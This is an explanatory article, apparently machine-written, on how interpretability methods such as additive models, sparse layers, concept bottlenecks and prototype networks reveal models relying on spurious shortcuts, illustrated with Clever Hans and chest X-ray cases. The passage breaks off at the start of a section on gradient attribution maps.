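# Checking the features a model relies on: how interpretability methods reveal spurious or implausible dependencies, and how far to trust them

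## What it means for a model to rely on an implausible feature

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic. His name now stands for a fault in machine learning, in which a trained model (a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output) gives right answers for a reason unrelated to the question. Interpretability methods try to show what a model uses to compute its answers, which may help a person notice a reason that makes no sense.

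Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in him and charged nothing for the exhibitions, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans that October and November and reported in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse needed to see a questioner who knew the answer. When Hans was shown numbers on cards, he tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present did. In tests with blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

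So the horse needed to see a person who knew the answer. People who asked Hans a question bent forward a little to watch his foot, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

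More successful exhibitions could not have exposed this, because the questioner normally knew the answer and stood in plain view. Close watching also failed, even though the commission included a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses. Changing the suspected cue while leaving everything else alone did expose it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name of the horse Clever Hans to image classifiers, including one that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Other research communities call much the same problem shortcut learning, simplicity bias or a lack of group robustness. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that each community mostly cites its own work.

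Larger models still have this problem. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked a set of openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that received only the text of the question scored 55.3%, beating two of the systems that also received the X-ray. On a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, and a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In a test similar to Pfungst's, the researchers then kept the question fixed and swapped in an X-ray from another patient with the opposite diagnosis. One medical system, LLaVA-Med-7B, changed none of its originally correct answers. Even the four systems that did use the image kept about half of their originally correct answers.

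### Features, reliance, and what makes a feature suspect

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's internal activity, that the model can use to compute its output. For example, the presence of a tag on an X-ray is a feature of the input. Inside a neural network, a feature may be the activity of one artificial neuron (a unit) or a pattern of activity across many neurons (a direction). A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the output.

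A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. This definition closely follows the one Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, which may predict the patient's age but has no clinical bearing on it. According to the paper, only someone with expertise in the field can ultimately determine that a signal is spurious.

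An implausible feature is one that a competent person sees no reason to use for the task. It may or may not be spurious. A lung texture that radiologists have no name for would look implausible but might turn out to be an early sign of disease. Conversely, a feature that looks anatomical to a layperson, such as the outline of the heart, can be spurious if its predictive power comes from how one hospital positions its patients.

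Machine learning papers use "spurious" in several senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to see how they used the word. In 44% it meant that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it (a paper could count under several headings). Only 4% used the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. That definition would count some reliable predictors as spurious. The height of the tide predicts how bright the night is because the moon drives both, and the prediction will keep working although neither causes the other.

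### An X-ray classifier that follows the tag

Suppose a classifier looks at two features of a chest X-ray, each either present (1) or absent (0). One is a genuine sign of disease and the other is a hospital tag. The classifier computes

score = 2 × sign + 3 × tag − 2.5

and outputs "sick" when the score is above zero. There are only four possible cases.

| Sign | Tag | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
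| absent | absent | −2.5 | well |
| present | absent | −0.5 | well |
| absent | present | 0.5 | sick |
| present | present | 2.5 | sick |

The diagnosis follows the tag in every row. The sign changes the score by 2 but never moves it across zero, so the classifier relies on the sign if the output is the score, but not if the output is the diagnosis. It relies on the tag in either case. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance by adding the tag to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the tag's class, then measuring the fraction that the model switches to that class. They treat a model as reliant above 0.85 and as clean below 0.1, and this classifier would score 1.

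Now suppose the sign matches the true label in 90% of images and the tag matches it in 95%, because the hospital that uses the tag happens to treat most of the sick patients. Test accuracy then depends entirely on how the tags are distributed between sick and healthy patients in the test images.

| Tags in the test set | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of the sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| as in the training data | 95% | 90% |
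| assigned by coin flip | 50% | 90% |
| swapped (tagged images lose the tag, the others gain one) | 5% | 90% |

The training worked correctly. If half the patients are sick and the two features err independently, they disagree on 14% of the images. Only the tag is right on 9.5% of the images, and only the sign is right on 4.5%. Following the tag when they disagree is therefore the best policy, and no rule built from these two features can exceed 95% accuracy on this data. A developer who chose between two models on test accuracy would keep the one that reads the tag over the one that reads the disease.

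Average accuracy on a test set from the same source does not reveal the fault, because the test set has the same link between tag and label. Delzer and Bender note that this is often true of test splits. The classifier misclassifies every image whose tag contradicts its label, but those images make up only 5% of the set, so they have little effect on the average.

The closest real case to this one is a pneumonia detector. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the pooled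 images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on pooled test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana. A good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

Testing at another hospital is the obvious but partial remedy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained COVID-19 detectors that lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. But patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model could use that shortcut and still do well on the outside test. In the toy example, the model would score 95% again at a second hospital that also tags its sick patients.

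### Encoded, used, justified

People who say a model "looks at" a feature often conflate three separate facts. A model encodes a feature if someone could recover it from the model's internal activity. It uses the feature if changing the feature changes the output, which is reliance as defined above. The feature justifies the output if it is a good reason for that output, which no measurement of the model can establish.

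It is well documented that a model can encode information without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can encode linguistic properties that the task does not need. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same gap between encoding and use in the human brain. The category of an object a person sees can be recovered from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

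The pneumonia study shows how easy it is to skip the step of checking that a model uses a feature. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two main sources, and heat maps showed that it had picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Retellings, including Bell and Wang's, often attribute this finding to the pneumonia network, but it shows only that a network can learn to identify the hospital from an X-ray. The evidence of use comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled images and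 fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but it doesn't single out the token, since most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital.

Sometimes the evidence concerns only the data. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), an investigation of clinical speech datasets, describes a result by Liu and colleagues, who classified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent stretches of recordings. This shows a flaw in the dataset. Any given model trained on the full recordings may or may not use the silence, though it would be surprising if none did.

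Justification is the hardest of the three, because a feature can predict the label everywhere and still be a bad reason. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Reliance on drains would produce such a gap, but the gap doesn't prove it, since patients with drains may differ in other ways. A model that relies on drains might transfer well to other hospitals, but Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department it could clear exactly the patients whom nobody has treated yet. It seems a stretch to call the drain spurious, since the disease is the reason it is there, but it is still an implausible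 basis for a diagnosis. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a similarly implausible "wiring" feature in a general-purpose model asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The feature responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor was already worried.

### Faithful explanations and sensible-looking ones

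An explanation of a model's output can also be good in two unrelated ways. A faithful explanation correctly reports what the model relies on, whether or not that reliance looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In this sense, "plausibility" describes an explanation rather than a feature.

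The X-ray classifier labels patients as sick because of the hospital tag. An explanation that cites the tag looks absurd but is faithful to the model, so it is more useful than a sensible-looking but false one that cites a sign of disease. People who choose explanation tools by how reasonable the output looks will tend to discard the tools that would have revealed the fault.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures only how convincing an explanation is, and should play no part in testing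 whether it is faithful. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and want researchers to measure degrees of it. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning.

This problem is more pressing with language models that explain themselves in fluent prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, and that a persuasive explanation can hide what influenced the answer. It cites studies in which people found the models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

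### The check, and two ways it can fail

These distinctions fix the order of work for anyone who wants to know whether a model relies on something it should not.

1. Obtain features that a person can read, either by building the model out of them or by extracting them from a finished model.
2. Try the reading tool on a model whose fault is already known, usually a planted shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that the testers put into the training data on purpose.
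3. Ask someone who knows the field which of the features are implausible.
4. Change each suspect feature alone and see whether the output changes.
5. If nothing turns up, work out what the clean result is worth, given that part of the model may contribute to the output without being readable.

The check can report a fault that the model does not have, or miss one that it does. Adebayo and colleagues built a measure of each error by comparing a model known to rely on a tag in the images with one known not to. If a tool gives similar explanations for both models on tagged images, it will wrongly suggest that the second model relies on the tag. If the explanations are similar on untagged images, someone who has not already thought of the tag will see no sign that the first model relies on it.

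False alarms and misses cause different harms. After a false alarm, a developer may discard a sound model or remove a real sign of disease from its inputs. After a miss, the tag-reading classifier is deployed at a hospital that uses tags differently, where its accuracy is 50%, or 5% if the tagging pattern is reversed. Step 4 guards well against false alarms because changing a feature the model ignores doesn't change the output. It protects far less against misses because it can only test features that someone already suspects.

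## Using models built so that their features can be read

The most direct way to make a model's features readable is to restrict the model's form before training, so that every prediction passes through quantities a person can inspect. The explanation is then part of the computation, so nobody has to check whether a separate explanation matches the model. Depending on the design, a reviewer examines a curve for each input, a short list of weights, a set of named concepts or a patch of a photograph.

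### Additive models and the asthma case

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives every input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the formula is

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the curve for input j at this patient's value. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A reviewer checks whether each curve rises and falls where it should. Each height is an amount added to the log-odds, so if the constant alone gives a 10% risk of death, a curve that adds 1 raises the risk to about 23%.

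An explainable boosting machine is a GAM in which each input's curve is the sum of many small decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs, each time fitting a tree that uses only one input to reduce the remaining error. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reviewer reads as heat maps.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used a model of this kind on an unresolved problem from the mid-1990s. A large project at that time had compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

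Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Caruana (2017) added in a keynote talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A system that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have taken away the care that made these patients look safe.

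The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged them too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but couldn't find out what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern for asthma, but in a single visible weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

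Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on 14,199 patients and 46 inputs from the same study. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. They describe repairing the model by deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They had centred each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions as a whole. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and recommend investigating before editing those terms.

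Another curve showed that the model hardly distinguished between heart rates from 40 to 120. When the researchers checked the data, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the value was 0, which stood for "normal or not measured".

As with the hospital tag, measuring test accuracy could not have revealed the problem with the asthma term. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so deleting the term would probably lower the measured AUC.

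### Equally accurate models with different curves

Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining the model would change the curves. If a team tries to repair the model by dropping asthma from the data and retraining, the model may learn part of the same pattern from correlated inputs such as wheezing, which makes the fault harder to see.

To see why, suppose that the sign of disease and the hospital tag always occur together in the training data for the X-ray classifier from the previous section. Training then provides no basis for choosing between the following models.

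| Weight on sign | Weight on tag | Contribution when both are present | Contribution when only the tag is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

All four models give the same output on every training image. A reviewer would pass the first, reject the third, and might take the fourth as evidence that the tag protects against disease. Each set of weights accurately describes its own model, and the models would give different outputs for a healthy patient with a tag. Correlation undermines any conclusion drawn from the weights about the data, or about the next model that someone trains on it.

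Statisticians call this problem concurvity when the model fits curves instead of weights. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it with a target that equalled one input, X₁, and did not depend on a second, X₂. When the two inputs were identical, additive neural networks spread the effect over both. With a penalty on the average correlation between the transformed inputs fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ), the networks used only one input, but which one was random. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.9, the penalised networks selected the correct input, X₁, more often.

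Checking the inputs for linear correlations can miss the problem. In a second experiment, X₂ was the absolute value of X₁, so the two had no linear correlation. Without the penalty, the network still learned two curves whose outputs had a correlation of 0.92.

The same ambiguity appears in real data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of GAM to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of three models with similar accuracy, one showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one. The first model's training method always extends the most informative input next, which concentrates the weight on a few strong inputs. The paper points out that such a model can absorb a racial bias through inputs correlated with race even when its race curve is flat.

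They therefore advise people looking for bias to use methods that spread weight over many inputs. The losses for small groups weakly support this advice. Switching to the sparser model raised the prediction loss by 0.5% overall and by 6.5% for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them. On a census dataset, the loss rose by 5.3% overall and by 19% for a group of 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

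The type of curve a model uses also determines which oddities a reviewer can see. In intensive-care data, Chang and colleagues found a sharp dip in the risk of death at 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Hospitals usually do not take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The tree-based model showed the dip clearly. A model made of smooth splines could not represent it and distorted the curve from 300 to 600, so a reviewer would not have noticed the problem.

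It seems wise, then, to fit more than one kind of additive model and compare the curves before deciding that the model's use of any input is sound. That is practical with 46 inputs, but less so with Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model, which had more than 4,000 terms. They could show only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. Additive models also need inputs that mean something by themselves, such as age or blood pressure, because a reviewer can learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel.

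### A sparse final layer on top of deep features

Most image and text classifiers compute a long list of internal features and then combine them in a last, linear layer. For each class,

score = β₀ + β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + … + βₖhₖ(x)

where hⱼ(x) is the activity of deep feature j on input x. The last layer is easy to read in principle, but a common image network called ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for each class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the deep features as they were and replaced the last layer with one in which most weights are zero.

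They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, a standard method in statistics. In its simplest form it chooses the weights that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − scoreᵢ)² + λ [ ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ βⱼ² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ| ]

The first part measures the error on N training examples, and the second penalises large weights. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it can set weights to exactly zero. With a single standardised feature whose correlation with the target is r, the best weight is zero unless |r| exceeds λα. Fitting starts with λ so high that every weight is zero, then lowers it in steps, which lets features gain nonzero weights. This produces a series of layers, called the regularisation path, from one that uses no features to a dense one. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

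On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 20 to 30 features per class were enough. The table gives the percentage accuracy when a layer uses all its features and when it uses only those with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text).

| Task | Dense layer, all | Dense layer, largest only | Sparse layer, all | Sparse layer, largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
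| Scenes in 10 classes | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |

The third row shows that the largest weights in an ordinary network can be a poor guide to how it works. The five most heavily weighted features of the dense sentiment layer gave 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so a reviewer who read only those five would have learned almost nothing about how the model reaches 91.5%.

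In one of two experiments by Wong and colleagues, online workers saw pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, and the features' weights. They then had to pick which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where guessing gives 33%. The pictures came from a network trained to withstand small deliberate distortions, because features of ordinary networks are often hard to make out, so workers might do worse with an ordinary network.

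In the other experiment, on spurious features, the researchers took pairs of classes that shared a deep feature and showed workers the three images from each class that activated it most. The workers said whether the images had a pattern in common, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings. They identified a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. The researchers then edited photographs to test some of the patterns. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model output "ballplayer", and adding water made it output "snorkel". These edits confirm that the model relies on the patterns in those examples. But nobody knew in advance how many spurious features the network had, so the experiment couldn't measure how many the workers missed.

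A sparse layer also revealed that Debiased-BERT, a text classifier trained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment, still relied on such identity words. Wong and colleagues listed the words that most activated the features in the sparse layer. Identity words no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words listed for features that counted against it. Adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the sparse model classify them as non-toxic 74% of the time. The same edit changed the original dense model's prediction 62% of the time, so the fault was also present in the model that people actually used.

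That last test was necessary because the sparse and dense layers are different models and may rely on different features. Like a sparse GAM, a sparse layer can also drop one of two correlated features and leave the reviewer unaware of it. The larger problem is that the reviewer can read the weights but has to infer what each deep feature responds to from example images or word lists.

### Concept bottlenecks

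A concept bottleneck model has internal features with names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input into a list of concept values and f turns those values into the label. A person chooses the concepts, and the training data must include their correct values. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten concepts that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For photographs of birds they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to predict one of 200 species.

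There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values and g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from its predictions, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

(error on the label) + λ × (error on the concepts)

so that a small λ lets the concept values drift from their names in order to improve the label.

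If f is linear, a reviewer can read its weights as in the sparse final layer, except that each weight now belongs to a named concept. The bird model's f is linear and has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. The knee model's f is a small neural network, so a reviewer can read the concepts but not how they combine. Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish these two properties in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They call a model representation-interpretable if its predictions depend only on units that people can interpret, and functionally interpretable if people can also follow the function that combines them.

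Later designs reduce how much a reviewer has to read by fixing in advance which concepts may affect which labels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) removes all other connections from the network. In its clothing example, the label "T-shirt" depends directly on one concept, "tops". A reviewer can then rule out many implausible dependencies between concepts and labels by looking at a diagram of the allowed connections.

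Concept bottlenecks also let a person correct a concept. If the model gives a high value for bone spurs but the radiologist sees only an artefact in the image, she can enter the right value and f will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A reviewer can also test reliance by changing one concept value and watching the output. This test shows how the output depends on the model's value for bone spurs, not on actual bone spurs in the knee.

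Correcting concepts can also make predictions worse. In a jointly trained knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The model's concept values no longer meant what their names suggested, a problem related to the leakage covered in a later section.

More important for someone looking for shortcuts, g, which predicts the concepts, is an ordinary deep network. A hospital tag cannot affect the predicted label directly, but it can raise the value of "bone spurs", and the reviewer would then see an explanation that looks sensible. Koh and colleagues note that a model that relies on spurious correlations can still predict concepts accurately on a validation set that contains the same correlations.

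They measured part of this problem by pasting each bird onto a new background. Each species had its own type of scenery in the training images, and they shuffled the scenery between species in the test images. A standard network got 63% of the test images wrong, and the concept bottlenecks got 48% to 50% wrong. The bottleneck helped because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so each concept appeared against many backgrounds. An error rate near one half is still high, and the benefit depends on the shortcut correlating more strongly with the label than with the concepts. If a hospital used its tag mainly on patients with bone spurs, the bottleneck might give no protection.

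### Prototypes, and what a network treats as similar

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier, ProtoPNet, that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It needs no concept labels. The network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and computes a list of numbers z for each cell. It also learns ten prototypes for each class, each of which is a list p of the same length. The similarity between the image and a prototype is

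max over cells of log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant. The similarity is large when some cell lies very close to the prototype and approaches zero as the distance grows. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the similarities.

During training, the procedure moves each prototype onto the nearest cell from a training image of its own class. Every prototype therefore corresponds to a patch of a photograph that the reviewer can look at. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network matched the head to a prototype head with a similarity score of 6.5 and the wing to a prototype wing with a score of 4.4.

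A reviewer would look for shortcuts by picking out the prototypes that show something other than the bird. Chen and colleagues report that background prototypes usually resemble patches from several species, so a program can remove them. A background that occurs with only one species would pass this filter and also makes the best shortcut, so a person still has to check the remaining prototypes.

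Looking at the matched prototypes works as a check only if the network's measure of similarity agrees with human judgment. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the two can differ. They took a photograph in which the network had matched a prototype head to a bird's head, and added noise too faint for people to see. The network then matched the prototype head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score, and still identified the species correctly. The noise was designed to cause this mismatch, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary use.

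Their other experiment is closer to practice. They planted a shortcut by picking half of the 200 species at random and saving all the training images of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the images came from different sources. When the test images were compressed too, the networks matched sensible parts of the birds. On the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The networks had relied on traces of compression, which a reviewer would have missed because the matched parts looked like ordinary heads and wings.

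Later methods were designed to give the reviewer more information about each match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds measurements of the visual characteristics that matter to a prototype, and describes a network that matched two patches by texture even though people would probably call the patches different. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what they share, such as a shade of blue. Neither method is likely to help much if people can barely see the shared property, as with compression. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, about which reviewers have weaker intuitions than they do about birds.

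### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on ProtoPNet, has made the best-known case for these designs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should not build opaque models for decisions in medicine or criminal justice and then try to explain them. She thinks this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that people should instead use models that are interpretable from the start. The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate, and that errors in high-stakes decisions also hurt people.

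The early comparisons give the reply only modest support.

| Readable model | Task and measure | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive with pair terms (Caruana and colleagues) | death from pneumonia, AUC | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Additive with pair terms (Caruana and colleagues) | hospital readmission, AUC | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint (Koh and colleagues) | arthritis grade, error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
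| Concept bottleneck, joint (Koh and colleagues) | bird species, accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, independent (Koh and colleagues) | bird species, accuracy | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Prototypes on VGG-19 (Chen and colleagues) | bird species, accuracy | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Prototypes on ResNet-152 (Chen and colleagues) | bird species, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.5% |

The opaque models in the first two rows are boosted trees. The mid-1990s neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. So readable models performed almost as well as opaque ones where each input already meant something to a doctor. They lose more on images, where the design has to impose a set of concepts or patches. The loss is largest for the independent bottleneck, whose concepts could not adapt to the task.

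These figures all date from 2021 or earlier and compare readable models with opaque ones of the same period and similar size. Recent work on concept bottlenecks accepts that they lose accuracy. Debot and Marra write that people can rarely list every concept a task needs, which makes some loss inevitable. A simple f can also reduce accuracy, even when the concepts are complete. For example, no linear layer can compute the label "exactly one of these two concepts is present" from the two values. Many newer models, including the one by Kalampalikis and colleagues, recover the accuracy with a side channel, a path from the input to the label that bypasses the concepts and carries information the reviewer cannot read.

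Measured accuracy is also a poor way to settle the dispute when models may be using shortcuts. In the X-ray example of the previous section, a readable model with the tag removed would appear to lose five points of accuracy. In the bird example, which used a real network, the opaque model did worse once the backgrounds were shuffled and the shortcut stopped working. Some of the accuracy that readable models seem to lose may come from such shortcuts, though the comparisons in the table can't show how much.

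Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong for tables of medical or legal records, where the reviewer can understand the inputs and little accuracy is lost. It is weaker for images, partly because more accuracy is lost and partly because the readable layer depends on a deep network that nobody can read.

### Extending readable design to language models

Language models are harder still, because they have no fixed list of inputs or concepts for a person to name. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried restricting the connections instead. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with almost all weights set to zero. They restricted every layer, whereas Wong and colleagues had made only the last layer sparse. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights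 in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had only a few connections to trace.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, which they call a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. At equal performance, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models. Removing a circuit but leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the model relied on that circuit.

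The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers its type, and a later step copies the type to the end of the string.

A second circuit, which decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, depends on the length of the list, even though length has no bearing on how many brackets are needed. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, treating a higher average as a sign of deeper nesting. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, closing them with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also misled it. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness on long lists.

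Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The units in the bracket circuit also had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

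Sparse models are unlikely to replace large language models, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small learned maps that translate each model's activity into the other's at each layer. They then changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and both come from a dense model with only four layers.

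## Attributing a prediction to parts of the input

Most deep networks lack the readable parts built into the models above. The most common way to inspect one is to score how much each part of the input contributed to a single prediction. Researchers call these scores attributions. For an image, they form a heat map, and a bright patch over a hospital tag would suggest that the model wrongly relies on the tag.

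"Contributed" can mean several things. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the model outputs one number but an explanation assigns one to every input feature, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Most methods narrow the choice by imposing axioms. The best known is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, the baseline. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy such axioms and still produce nothing useful.

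### Gradient maps

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

attributionⱼ = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

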